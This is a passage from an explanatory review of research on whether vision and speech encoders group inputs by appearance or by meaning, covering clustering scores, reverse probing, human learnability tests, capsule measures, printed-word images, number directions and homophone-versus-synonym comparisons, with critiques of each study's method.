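Lowe and colleagues used AMI to compare encoders on 26 datasets. All were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories of photographs, either with the labels or by one of four label-free methods. Three of these methods, MoCo-v3, DINO and VICReg, train an encoder in different ways to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same picture. The fourth, MAE, trains it to predict hidden parts of a picture, as BEIT does.

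Lowe and colleagues averaged the results over six clustering procedures. Most of these worked on vectors that UMAP had first reduced, typically to 50 dimensions, because this gave the best agreement with the labels. The scores therefore describe the vectors after UMAP had exaggerated or blurred their groups. But a false cluster would normally lower the score, because they checked the clusters against labels.

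The table leaves out MAE. The first column of figures compares the AMI of the label-free encoders with that of the encoders trained on labels. The second shows how the label-free encoders' AMI changed after further training on the ImageNet categories. Both columns are in percentage points.

| Test images | Label-free minus labelled | Change after training on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to ImageNet | −9.8 | +11.1 |
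| ImageNet categories as sketches, art or altered photographs | −7.5 | +8.1 |
| Similar photographs, new categories | −10.7 | +11.0 |
| Narrow categories, such as bird species | no significant difference | +0.1 |
| Far from ImageNet, such as textures, digits and tissue samples | +4.1 | −5.8 |

Training on labels improves the grouping of things in ImageNet's categories, and of things that look like them, but makes other groupings worse. This fits the idea that labels pull vectors towards a particular vocabulary. It doesn't show that label-free encoders are better at perceptual concepts, because the last row mixes textures with the ages of faces and the names of digits.

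MAE did badly at first, but further training on labels improved its results on every type of dataset, and it then did better than all the other encoders trained on labels. BEIT's captions likewise became better than CLIP's after similar training. Learning to predict hidden patches apparently produces vectors that contain useful information about categories but don't cluster by category.

Lowe and colleagues also tested how much clusters depend on the background, using ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad categories. In some versions, the object has been cut out and pasted onto another photograph's background, taken either from the same category or from a random one. These are the AMI scores, in per cent, for encoders with the same vision-transformer architecture:

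| Encoder | Original | Background only | Object on same-category background | Object on random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 61 | 27 | 66 | 51 |
| MoCo-v3 | 62 | 23 | 65 | 44 |
| DINO | 72 | 25 | 73 | 61 |
| MAE | 44 | 9 | 25 | 15 |
| MAE, then trained on labels | 66 | 25 | 69 | 54 |

Giving the object a random background lowers every score, so clusters that seem to match the object's name partly reflect its surroundings. Lowe and colleagues report that the loss was nearly twice as large for encoders trained without labels. This description best fits the older ResNet-50 architecture, for which those encoders lost 19 to 30 per cent of their score and the encoder trained with labels lost 14 per cent. With the vision transformer, MoCo-v3 lost more than the encoder trained with labels, but DINO lost less. Lowe and colleagues suggest that DINO's training teaches a transformer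 to attend to the main object.

MAE's score fell from 44 to 25 even when the pasted background came from the right category. Its clusters seem to depend on the whole picture, possibly including the visible edges of the pasted object. Backgrounds alone scored only 9, which might suggest that a BEIT-like encoder wouldn't form a group from water alone, but this score is an average over nine categories, only one of which is fish, and could easily hide a single strong group.

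Calculating a silhouette score doesn't require labels. Lowe and colleagues found that the score ranked clusterings much as AMI did, especially after reduction with UMAP, so it is useful for choosing between encoders on new pictures. However, the impostor datasets give a reason to doubt that it measures how separate the groups are in the original space.

### Predicting clusters from attributes

NMI compares clusters with one set of labels at a time. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, use many sets at once. Their method, **reverse probing**, turns an ordinary probe around and predicts a vector's cluster from labels:

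1. Run the encoder on the ImageNet photographs and group the vectors into 1,000 clusters with k-means.
2. Describe each photograph by a list of attributes. These are its ImageNet category and the outputs of classifiers trained on other datasets to recognise objects, scenes, materials, textures and so on.
3. Train a linear classifier on some of the photographs to predict the cluster from the attributes.
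4. Use its errors on the remaining photographs to estimate I(C; A) = H(C) − H(C | A), where A is the list of attributes, and normalise the result.

As with ordinary probes, the errors give only a lower bound on the information. Using more clusters raises the information, so Laina and colleagues use the same number for every encoder.

They illustrate the difference from ordinary probes with four clusters: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. If the two red clusters sit at opposite corners of a square, no straight line separates red from blue, and a linear probe for colour scores 50 per cent. The reverse probe succeeds because "red" and "square" together identify one cluster. An encoder can therefore group pictures by a combination of properties without having a separate direction for each property.

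The next table shows how well ImageNet categories alone predict the clusters of several encoders trained without labels, and how much each group of attributes adds. Scores are NMI in per cent.

| Encoder | Categories alone | + objects | + scene | + material | + texture and colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 47.70 | 2.73 | 2.92 | 2.93 | 1.04 |
| MoCo-v2 | 57.39 | 2.43 | 2.09 | 2.03 | 0.43 |
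| SwAV | 61.94 | 2.42 | 1.92 | 2.01 | 0.23 |
| MoCo-v3 | 67.69 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 0.21 | −0.36 |

Unlike the properties in Animals with Attributes 2, these attributes can add information beyond the category name, because classifiers labelled each photograph separately and two photographs of the same category can have different scenes. Scene and material each add about three points for MoCo-v1, so photographs of the same thing tend to fall into different clusters if their surroundings differ.

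The additions are small, and they shrink as the encoders improve. None of these encoders trained on labels, yet the best one's clusters match names most closely, and scene and material explain almost nothing more. This is evidence against the idea that label-free training always leads to perceptual groups. With all the attributes together, the NMI is 55.94 for MoCo-v1, 71.45 for MoCo-v3, and highest, at 83.20, for an encoder of the same architecture trained on labels.

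Texture and colour add least, so the perceptual part of these clusters seems to be mostly about context. But the texture classifier may do badly on ordinary photographs, which would make its labels less useful for the reverse probe. The negative figure must be an estimation error, since extra information can't in principle make clusters less predictable. Differences of a few tenths of a point, including what scene and material add for MoCo-v3, are therefore probably too small to interpret.

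Laina and colleagues also looked at pairs of clusters that the reverse probe confused until it received a new group of attributes. Two MoCo-v2 clusters contained French horns, and the attribute "person" helped to tell them apart. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so comparing the clusters with ImageNet labels would have counted this split as a mistake.

### Clusters that people can learn

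A cluster may follow a visible pattern that no available attribute describes. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, tested for such patterns by showing people ten pictures from a cluster and asking which of two new pictures belonged with them. Guessing would be right half the time. If people choose well, the cluster is **learnable**. In a second version, they replaced the ten pictures with a short written description to test whether the cluster is **describable**.

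The clusters came from two label-free methods, MoCo-v1 and SeLa, with 3,000 from each. Laina and colleagues sorted them by "purity", which is 1 if all the pictures in a cluster have the same ImageNet label and falls towards 0 as the labels become more mixed. They tested ten clusters from each range of purity.

| Encoder and purity | Ten examples, random alternative | Ten examples, alternative from a similar cluster | Written description, random alternative |
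|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, 0.3 to 0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 84.2% |
| SeLa, 0.5 to 0.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 94.3% |
| SeLa, 0.9 to 1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 98.8% |
| MoCo, 0.3 to 0.4 | 89.8% | 56.8% | 78.3% |
| MoCo, 0.5 to 0.6 | 96.5% | 62.5% | 96.5% |
| MoCo, 0.9 to 1.0 | 99.2% | 74.8% | 98.5% |

For clusters with a purity between 0.5 and 0.6, people were right about 97 per cent of the time. Purity is 1 minus the entropy of the labels divided by its maximum, so a cluster at 0.6 is as mixed as one spread evenly over 16 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. A cluster can therefore match category names poorly without being arbitrary. Some clusters were narrower than a named category. For example, SeLa separated portraits of snow leopards from full-body views, and beach volleyball from indoor volleyball.

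Telling a cluster's pictures from a random one is an easy test, though. If a cluster contains 16 breeds of dog, participants only have to notice that the other picture isn't a dog. When the other picture came from the most similar cluster, accuracy fell to between 55 and 75 per cent. K-means produced three times as many clusters as ImageNet has categories, so it probably split many groups where people see no difference.

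A cluster that people can learn from pictures but not from words might reflect a perceptual concept that has no name. MoCo's least pure clusters fit that pattern, with 89.8 per cent for examples and 78.3 per cent for descriptions. SeLa's show the reverse, and with only ten clusters in each group, a few unusual ones could account for either result. A cluster that people can describe isn't necessarily lexical. The description "low quality photo", which worked better than examples, refers entirely to how the pictures look.

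### The shape of the region a concept occupies

Instead of clustering the vectors, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, start from a label and measure the region in which its examples lie. They describe the region as a **capsule**, a cone around a central direction, cut off at a minimum and a maximum length. To fit one to 50 examples, they take the average direction as the axis a, and make the cone just wide enough and the range of lengths just large enough to include every example. A vector x lies inside if

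1 − cos(x, a) ≤ s and n_low ≤ ‖x‖ ≤ n_high

where s is the width of the cone. They then test the capsule on new examples. Coverage is the share of new examples of the concept that fall inside. Disentanglement compares this share, ρ⁺, with the share of other examples that fall inside, ρ⁻:

disentanglement = ρ⁺ / (ρ⁺ + ρ⁻)

A score of 0.5 means that the region contains the concept's examples no more often than it contains anything else.

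Of Tang and colleagues' measures, only disentanglement provides evidence about the concepts. Average coverage was 0.943, almost entirely because of how they fit the capsules, although they present it as evidence that the capsules generalise. Each capsule has three limits, each the largest of 50 earlier values, and a new example has about a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding any given limit. Expected coverage is therefore about 1 − 3/51, or 0.941, whether or not the examples have anything in common.

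| Concepts | Model | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | CLIP ViT-B/32, image encoder | 0.551 |
| Visual | Qwen2-VL-2B, image encoder | 0.504 |
| Lexical | Qwen2.5-1.5B, text only | 0.786 |
| Categories of meaning | Qwen2.5-1.5B, text only | 0.566 |

Models appear to separate lexical concepts more clearly than visual ones, but most of this difference may come from repeating the same word in each lexical set. A "visual" concept here is a set of photographs in which people marked an object or region with the same word, so it can be a category as well as a property. The photographs usually contain other things too. A "lexical" concept is a set of places where the same word, or a few related ones, occurs in text, and a language model's vectors at those places share the word itself. When Tang and colleagues grouped words in the same model by human labels for their meaning, the score fell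 to 0.566, close to CLIP's score for photographs.

The visual scores also depend on the least typical of the 50 photographs, because one odd example widens the whole cone to include many unrelated pictures, even if a linear probe could easily separate the rest. For a fair comparison, one would fit capsules to "striped" and "zebra" in the same encoder with the same photographs, leaving out the most extreme examples.

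Visual concepts became more distinct towards the final layers of several image encoders, while lexical concepts became less distinct in the later layers of Qwen2.5. Tang and colleagues also found that the cones in the last block of a CLIP model narrowed during training, from a width of about 0.61 to 0.28. Narrower cones aren't necessarily better separated, because the vectors of all the photographs might have moved closer together.

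Even a single perceptual word may not correspond to a single group. In layer 12 of CLIP ViT-B/32, the photographs marked "stripes" fell into two sets, one close to the central direction and one further away. Tang and colleagues interpret these as two clusters, but they measured only the angle from the central direction, so the further set could be scattered in many directions. This could happen if striped shirts, zebras and road crossings have little in common in CLIP's vectors apart from the stripes.

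## Test images that separate appearance from meaning

Things with the same name usually look alike. If an encoder puts photographs of squirrels close together, it may be grouping them by fur and build or by category. Both explanations predict the same vectors. Changing the background removes one visual clue, but the animal still looks like a squirrel. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need pairs of images that look alike but mean different things, and pairs that mean the same thing but look different.

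| Pair of images | Looks | Meaning | If vectors follow appearance | If vectors follow meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs of squirrels on branches | alike | same | close | close |
| The printed words "horse" and "house" | alike | different | close | far apart |
| A photograph of a horse and the printed word "horse" | unlike | same | far apart | close |
| A photograph of a horse and one of a bus | unlike | different | far apart | far apart |

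Ordinary photograph collections mostly contain pairs like those in the top and bottom rows, where the hypotheses make the same prediction. Only the middle rows can separate them. Since an encoder can record both appearance and meaning, the informative result is usually which of the two middle pairs is closer together in the encoder's representation, and in which layers.

### Words shown as images

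Printed words suit this design because the spelling of most English words says little about what they mean. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) built a dataset of word-image pairs that are either synonyms, which share a meaning but look different, or "paronyms", which look alike but differ in meaning. They wanted to explain typographic attacks, in which text in a picture misleads a model about what the picture shows.

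Wang and Ma compared layers by intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions a set of vectors varies in. In later layers, intrinsic dimension fell while accuracy on meaning rose. They attribute most of the improvement to the model getting better at telling similar spellings apart, rather than to it building up meaning step by step. A layer that separates "horse" from "house" more clearly will produce fewer errors about meaning, even if it brings "horse" no closer to "pony". Clear separation by meaning appeared only in the network's final block.

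Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* that the models' ability to read text in images appeared abruptly and late in training, whereas their understanding of what pictures show grew gradually from the start. Their ability to match a picture with an image of the corresponding text developed even more slowly.

Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, compared CLIP with two label-free encoders, DINO and MAE, all with about 1 billion parameters and trained on the same web images. Their main test uses the third row of the table above:

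1. Run the frozen encoder on photographs of 143 kinds of object, and on images of the objects' printed names in various fonts, sizes and backgrounds.
2. Train a linear probe to name the objects in the photographs, using the vectors from one layer.
3. Test the probe on the printed names.
4. Swap the two sets of images, repeat, and average the results.

They also trained probes on printed words to predict three levels of information. The spelling probes predicted which letters a word contains and how long it is. The grammar probes predicted whether it is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. The meaning probes predicted whether a word is abstract or concrete, and which of ten categories, such as fruit or vehicle, it belongs to. Because these tasks have different numbers of possible answers, the score is the share of the possible improvement over chance:

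score = (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

With four possible answers, chance is 25 per cent, so an accuracy of 70 per cent scores 45/75, or 0.6.

A probe for word length can succeed by using only the width of the word in the image, because long words are wider. To measure this effect, Karki and colleagues replaced each word with a plain rectangle whose width was proportional to the word's number of letters. They trained the same probe on the rectangles and subtracted its score from the score for real words. For example, if the probe is 55 per cent accurate on the rectangles, its score is 0.4, and subtracting that from the 0.6 for real words leaves 0.2.

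The subtraction is probably too strict for word length. In most fonts "illicit" is much narrower than "mammoth", although both have seven letters, so a rectangle drawn from the letter count is a more exact guide to length than the word's own width. The subtraction also penalises an encoder that reads letters well if it also measures widths well.

The rectangles may matter more for the other probes. Karki and colleagues used them only for word length and concreteness, and for concreteness they had already matched the lengths of the abstract and concrete words. But a word that contains a "z" is likely to be longer than a common word without one, and adverbs tend to be longer than nouns. Many adverbs also end in "-ly", so a grammar probe could do quite well by detecting those two letters. Invented words such as "blickly" would test this, because a probe that classifies "blickly" as an adverb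 is relying on the ending.

Random labels gave scores near chance, as one would hope. The table shows the pattern for the real ones.

| Encoder | Spelling | Grammar | Meaning | From photograph to word and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 1 billion parameters | emerges early | peaks in middle layers | deepest layers | deepest layers |
| DINO, 1 billion | strong | weak | almost none | near chance throughout |
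| MAE, 1 billion | strong | weak | almost none | near chance throughout |
| DINO, 7 billion | strong | stronger | deepest layers | clear in deep layers |

In CLIP, recognition of photographs began to improve steeply about 40 per cent of the way through the network, and recognition of printed words at about 60 per cent. Transfer between the two rose noticeably only in the last tenth. The smaller DINO and MAE recognised both well by about two thirds of the way through, but never connected them. So an encoder can recognise horses and the printed word "horse" without representing any link between the two.

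Karki and colleagues then set the two middle rows of the first table against each other. For 90 of the objects, they found an unrelated word that differs by one letter, such as "house" for "horse" and "noose" for "goose", and calculated

gap = cos(photograph, right word) − cos(photograph, similar word)

In the early and middle layers, all three encoders placed a photograph of a horse about as close to the word "house" as to the word "horse". In CLIP's deepest layers, "horse" was closer. DINO and MAE models of this size showed no such difference in any layer. The CLIP result is better evidence that a model encodes meaning than the category probes are, because neither the spelling nor the width of "horse" can explain why it is nearer than "house" to a picture of the animal.

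CLIP's training may explain both the link between printed words and photographs and its position in the deepest layers. Karki and colleagues cite earlier work which found that most of CLIP's training images containing text have captions that repeat the text. Training therefore pulls the representations of the printed word "horse" and a photograph of a horse towards the same caption, "horse", which brings them close together. Because this matching takes place at the network's output, one would expect the effect to appear in the deepest layers. The probes for grammar peak before those for meaning, but this doesn't show that CLIP processes a word's grammar before its meaning.

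The larger DINO is harder to explain this way because it trained without captions. It is one of Fan and colleagues' encoders, so writing in its training images may have supplied the link. Increasing the model's size from 300 million to 2 billion parameters, with the same 2 billion training images, mainly improved the spelling scores, so extra parameters alone weren't enough. The 7-billion-parameter version also trained on four times as many images, so the effects of size and data can't be separated. Choosing training images with more text improved transfer only modestly in the 2-billion-parameter version.

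CLIP's deepest layers also matched phrases such as "3 apples" and "tiny orange" to the right picture of fruit more often than chance, though still not often. CLIP did worst on descriptions such as "apple right of banana", where a model also has to use the order of the words.

The smaller DINO and MAE may also have scored near chance because all images of printed words share a look that photographs lack, which could shift all their vectors by roughly the same amount. A probe trained on photographs would then fail on printed words even if the word vectors were arranged relative to one another just as the photograph vectors are. Subtracting each set's average vector before training the probe would remove this shift.

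### The same number in unlike images

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, avoided that problem by comparing differences between vectors, which cancels any constant shift. They studied 46 encoders and ten changes, including two to three, dog to horse and young to old. Each change appears in several kinds of image, which they call **regimes**. For number, the regimes are handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots.

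The method works like this for fingers and spheres:

1. Take 100 images of two fingers and 100 of three fingers, and pair them so that the total distance between paired vectors is as small as possible. This should match hands with similar poses and lighting.
2. Subtract the "two" vector from the "three" vector in each pair, and average the differences to get a direction.
3. Calculate how well the direction agrees with individual differences between two and three fingers, using the average cosine similarity. The pair being tested is left out when calculating the direction.
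4. Calculate how well the same direction agrees with the differences between two and three spheres.

Step 3 measures what Sonthalia and colleagues call local linearity, and step 4 measures global linearity. **Fragmented linearity** means that an encoder has one consistent direction for "one more" for images of fingers and another for images of spheres, but the two directions are largely or entirely unrelated. A linear probe trained on fingers would be useless for spheres, although probes trained separately on each could work well.

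| Change | Above chance within a kind of image | Above chance across kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% |

The test in the middle column is easy to pass. Its chance level comes from differences between random pairs of images, which point in all directions, so almost any consistent visible difference between the two groups would beat it. The last column is more informative, but an encoder could pass the tests in the top two rows by appearance alone. As Sonthalia and colleagues point out, a sketched horse keeps the shape of a horse, and wrinkles show age on hands as well as on faces.

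Number is a better test, and the five encoders in the next table differ on it. Four kinds of image give 12 ways to learn a direction from one kind and test it on another.

| Encoder | Agreement within a kind | Tests across kinds above chance | Agreement in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on category labels | 0.45 to 0.59 | 4 of 12 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| MAE | 0.52 to 0.67 | 2 of 12 | 0.30 to 0.34 |
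| DINOv3 | 0.47 to 0.61 | 6 of 12 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| CLIP | 0.51 to 0.74 | 12 of 12 | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| SigLIP | 0.65 to 0.86 | 12 of 12 | 0.17 to 0.54 |

MAE's direction carries over only between dots and spheres, which look alike. DINOv3's carries over among dots, spheres and fingers, but not to or from digits. Three dots, three spheres and three fingers all show three things, whereas a handwritten 3 is a single shape that stands for three only by convention. Of these five encoders, only CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on captions, connect the digits to all the other images. We would expect this if the link came from words, since people write "three" about all four. However, the comparison covers very few encoders, and an agreement of 0.08 is tiny, because it means the directions are about 85 degrees apart, when unrelated ones would be 90 degrees apart.

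A direction can also transfer from dots to spheres because of something other than number. Three dots cover more of the picture than two dots of the same size, so an encoder that recorded only the covered area would appear to share a direction for number between dots and spheres. Using images with equal covered area would rule this out.

Appearance alone might explain high agreement in the results for cleanliness. Between kitchens and other rooms, agreement for "clean to dirty" was about 0.6 for MAE and 0.19 to 0.25 for CLIP. MAE was trained without words, so it seems unlikely that it represents the concept of dirtiness better than CLIP does. Dirty kitchens and other dirty rooms are both full of visible clutter, which MAE may represent more prominently.

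Across the 46 encoders, those with more consistent directions within each kind of image also tended to have more consistent directions across kinds, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) from 0.38 to 0.89 over the ten changes. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that separate directions gradually merge into a shared one as encoders improve, but they don't claim that one causes the other. Noise may explain part of the correlation, because if the vectors contain many irrelevant details, individual differences are noisy and both scores fall. Dividing the agreement across kinds by the agreement within the second kind roughly corrects for this. For a direction learned from dots and tested on spheres, the corrected figures are 0.11 for the encoder trained on labels, 0.40 for CLIP and 0.70 for SigLIP, so noise doesn't account for the differences between these three.

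Four of the study's seven encoders trained on masked images are versions of BEIT, and their file names show that all four were further trained on ImageNet categories. The study therefore can't show how BEIT would behave without training on labels.

### Words that sound alike and words that mean the same

Researchers apply the same design to speech, with sound in place of appearance. In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) tested six models trained on recordings without transcripts. They cut single words out of recorded audiobooks and ran each model on the isolated words. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the vectors for many pairs of words that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", and many pairs with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "puppy". They subtracted the similarity of random pairs, since these models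 give even unrelated words very similar vectors.

They counted two words as near-homophones if

(number of sounds to change, add or remove) / (number of sounds in the longer word) ≤ 0.4

"Mind" and "mound" differ in one sound out of four, a difference of 0.25. In every layer of every model, near-homophones were closer than synonyms, and synonyms were generally a little closer than random pairs. The order was the same when English words were compared with words in six other languages. The models therefore put some words with the same meaning closer together even across languages, though part of this effect could come from related words that also sound alike, such as "music" and the Spanish "música".

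The criterion for near-homophones is stricter than the one for synonyms. Only one random pair in a thousand sounds similar enough to count as a near-homophone. For synonyms, Choi and colleagues accepted any two words that share a sense in WordNet. "Read" and "take" qualify because both can mean "study", but even a model that represented meaning perfectly would not place them close together. Running a text model on the same pairs would show how close these synonyms ought to be.

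Choi and colleagues also explain why speech models can score highly on tasks that seem to require meaning, such as working out what a speaker wants from a command (for example, to change the language). On the standard version of one dataset, a simple classifier got every command right using only a count of each word, with no information about what the words mean, so the task requires only the identity of the words.

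Later studies mostly confirm the order. Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives*, tested four codecs, which compress speech into codes that a language model can process. All four recorded much more about sound than about meaning, even though engineers often call some of these codes "semantic".

In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) object to cosine similarity as a measure because it treats all the numbers in a vector alike, so a few that record meaning can have little effect on the score. Suppose a vector has 1,000 numbers of similar size and 10 of them record meaning. Two synonyms that agree on those 10 and are otherwise unrelated have an average similarity of about 0.01, yet a linear probe could easily read the meaning. The result for speech therefore shows that sound dominates the distances,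 but not how much information about meaning the vectors contain.

Huo and Dunbar instead used a probe, after removing information about individual speech sounds. From the vector for each short stretch of speech, they subtracted an estimate of the average vector for the sound at that moment. In layer 9 of HuBERT, one of the models that Choi and colleagues had tested, this cut a probe's accuracy at naming the sound from 86 to 28 per cent. But probes on the middle-to-late layers could identify the word about as well as before, at somewhat over 90 per cent. When Huo and Dunbar subtracted averages for sequences of three sounds, accuracy on longer words dropped substantially but stayed far above chance. The model must gather information from the rest of the word and make it available throughout. Huo and Dunbar note that this concerns the word's identity, not its meaning. A code with one number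 per word would pass their test even if it placed "dog" no closer to "puppy" than to "dig".

In *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025) found that training on images made a speech model better at identifying words but did not make the distances between its representations follow the words' meanings. They repeated the word-pair test on wav2vec2, a model trained on speech, and on a version trained further on images and spoken captions. The further training brought recordings of the same word much closer together. It did not bring synonyms closer, and in later layers they moved slightly apart.

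They then grouped words by topic, such as vegetables or financial terms, and searched for the few directions that best separate the groups. The table gives silhouette scores from one of the best layers of each model.

| Model | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 (speech) | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| The same, with images | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| BERT (text) | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| The same, with images | 0.62 | 0.42 |

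Training with images improved the text model's groups but worsened the speech model's. The high scores for wav2vec2 also seem to support Huo and Dunbar's objection, because they suggest that a small part of the vectors contains information about meaning. But there were only 117 words, each represented by 768 numbers, and Sauter and colleagues used the group labels to find the directions, so random groups might score nearly as well. The scores are also suspicious because a model trained only on audio beat BERT on words like "justice" and "honesty".

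Other evidence doesn't depend on this search. The 2026 paper *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* cites work in which the similarity of speech vectors for whole sentences matched human judgments of meaning better than the words alone would explain.

Even perfect homophones would not completely separate sound from meaning. *Letters hide the truth from our eyes* (2026) analysed television news recordings of 35 pairs of English words that are spelled differently but supposedly pronounced the same. The recordings differed systematically within pairs, and not only in length, so a model could partly tell the two words apart by sound. Synthetic speech could make the two words sound identical, but it would sound less like the speech the models trained on.

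### Frequency, artificial images and use

Common words can look like meaningful ones. An encoder has seen "goose" far more often than "noose", so it may read "goose" better or place it closer to pictures in general. Either would produce the gap that Karki and colleagues found for photographs of geese. The solution is to test each pair in both directions where both words name something visible. For "horse" and "house", one would add the gap for photographs of horses to the gap for photographs of houses:

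[cos(horse photo, "horse") − cos(horse photo, "house")] + [cos(house photo, "house") − cos(house photo, "horse")]

If "house" is closer to every photograph by the same amount, that amount cancels, and the remainder depends on how well the word matches the picture.

Printed words on plain backgrounds and synthetic dots are also unlike most of an encoder's training images. A failure could mean that the encoder lacks the concept or that it handles such images badly. Photographs of some animals avoid this problem. Flying squirrels and sugar gliders look much alike, but one is a rodent and the other a marsupial. A chihuahua and a Great Dane look very different, but both are dogs. Photographs of these animals could test whether BEIT's vectors group animals by appearance. If they do, the flying squirrel's vector should be nearer to the glider's than to a ground squirrel's, and the two dogs' vectors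 should not be especially close.

None of these tests alone shows that a model uses what the researchers found. Typographic attacks give some evidence that it does, since text in a picture changes a model's answer. Wang and Ma also report that further training of the final block, where meaning becomes distinct, made the model more resistant to such attacks. The steering method used on LLaVA-Next could test whether a model uses number. Researchers would learn the direction from two to three with pictures of fingers, add it to the vectors for a picture of two spheres, and have the language model count the spheres. If the answer changes to three while the description of the spheres stays the same, the model uses a direction for number that doesn't depend on what is being counted.
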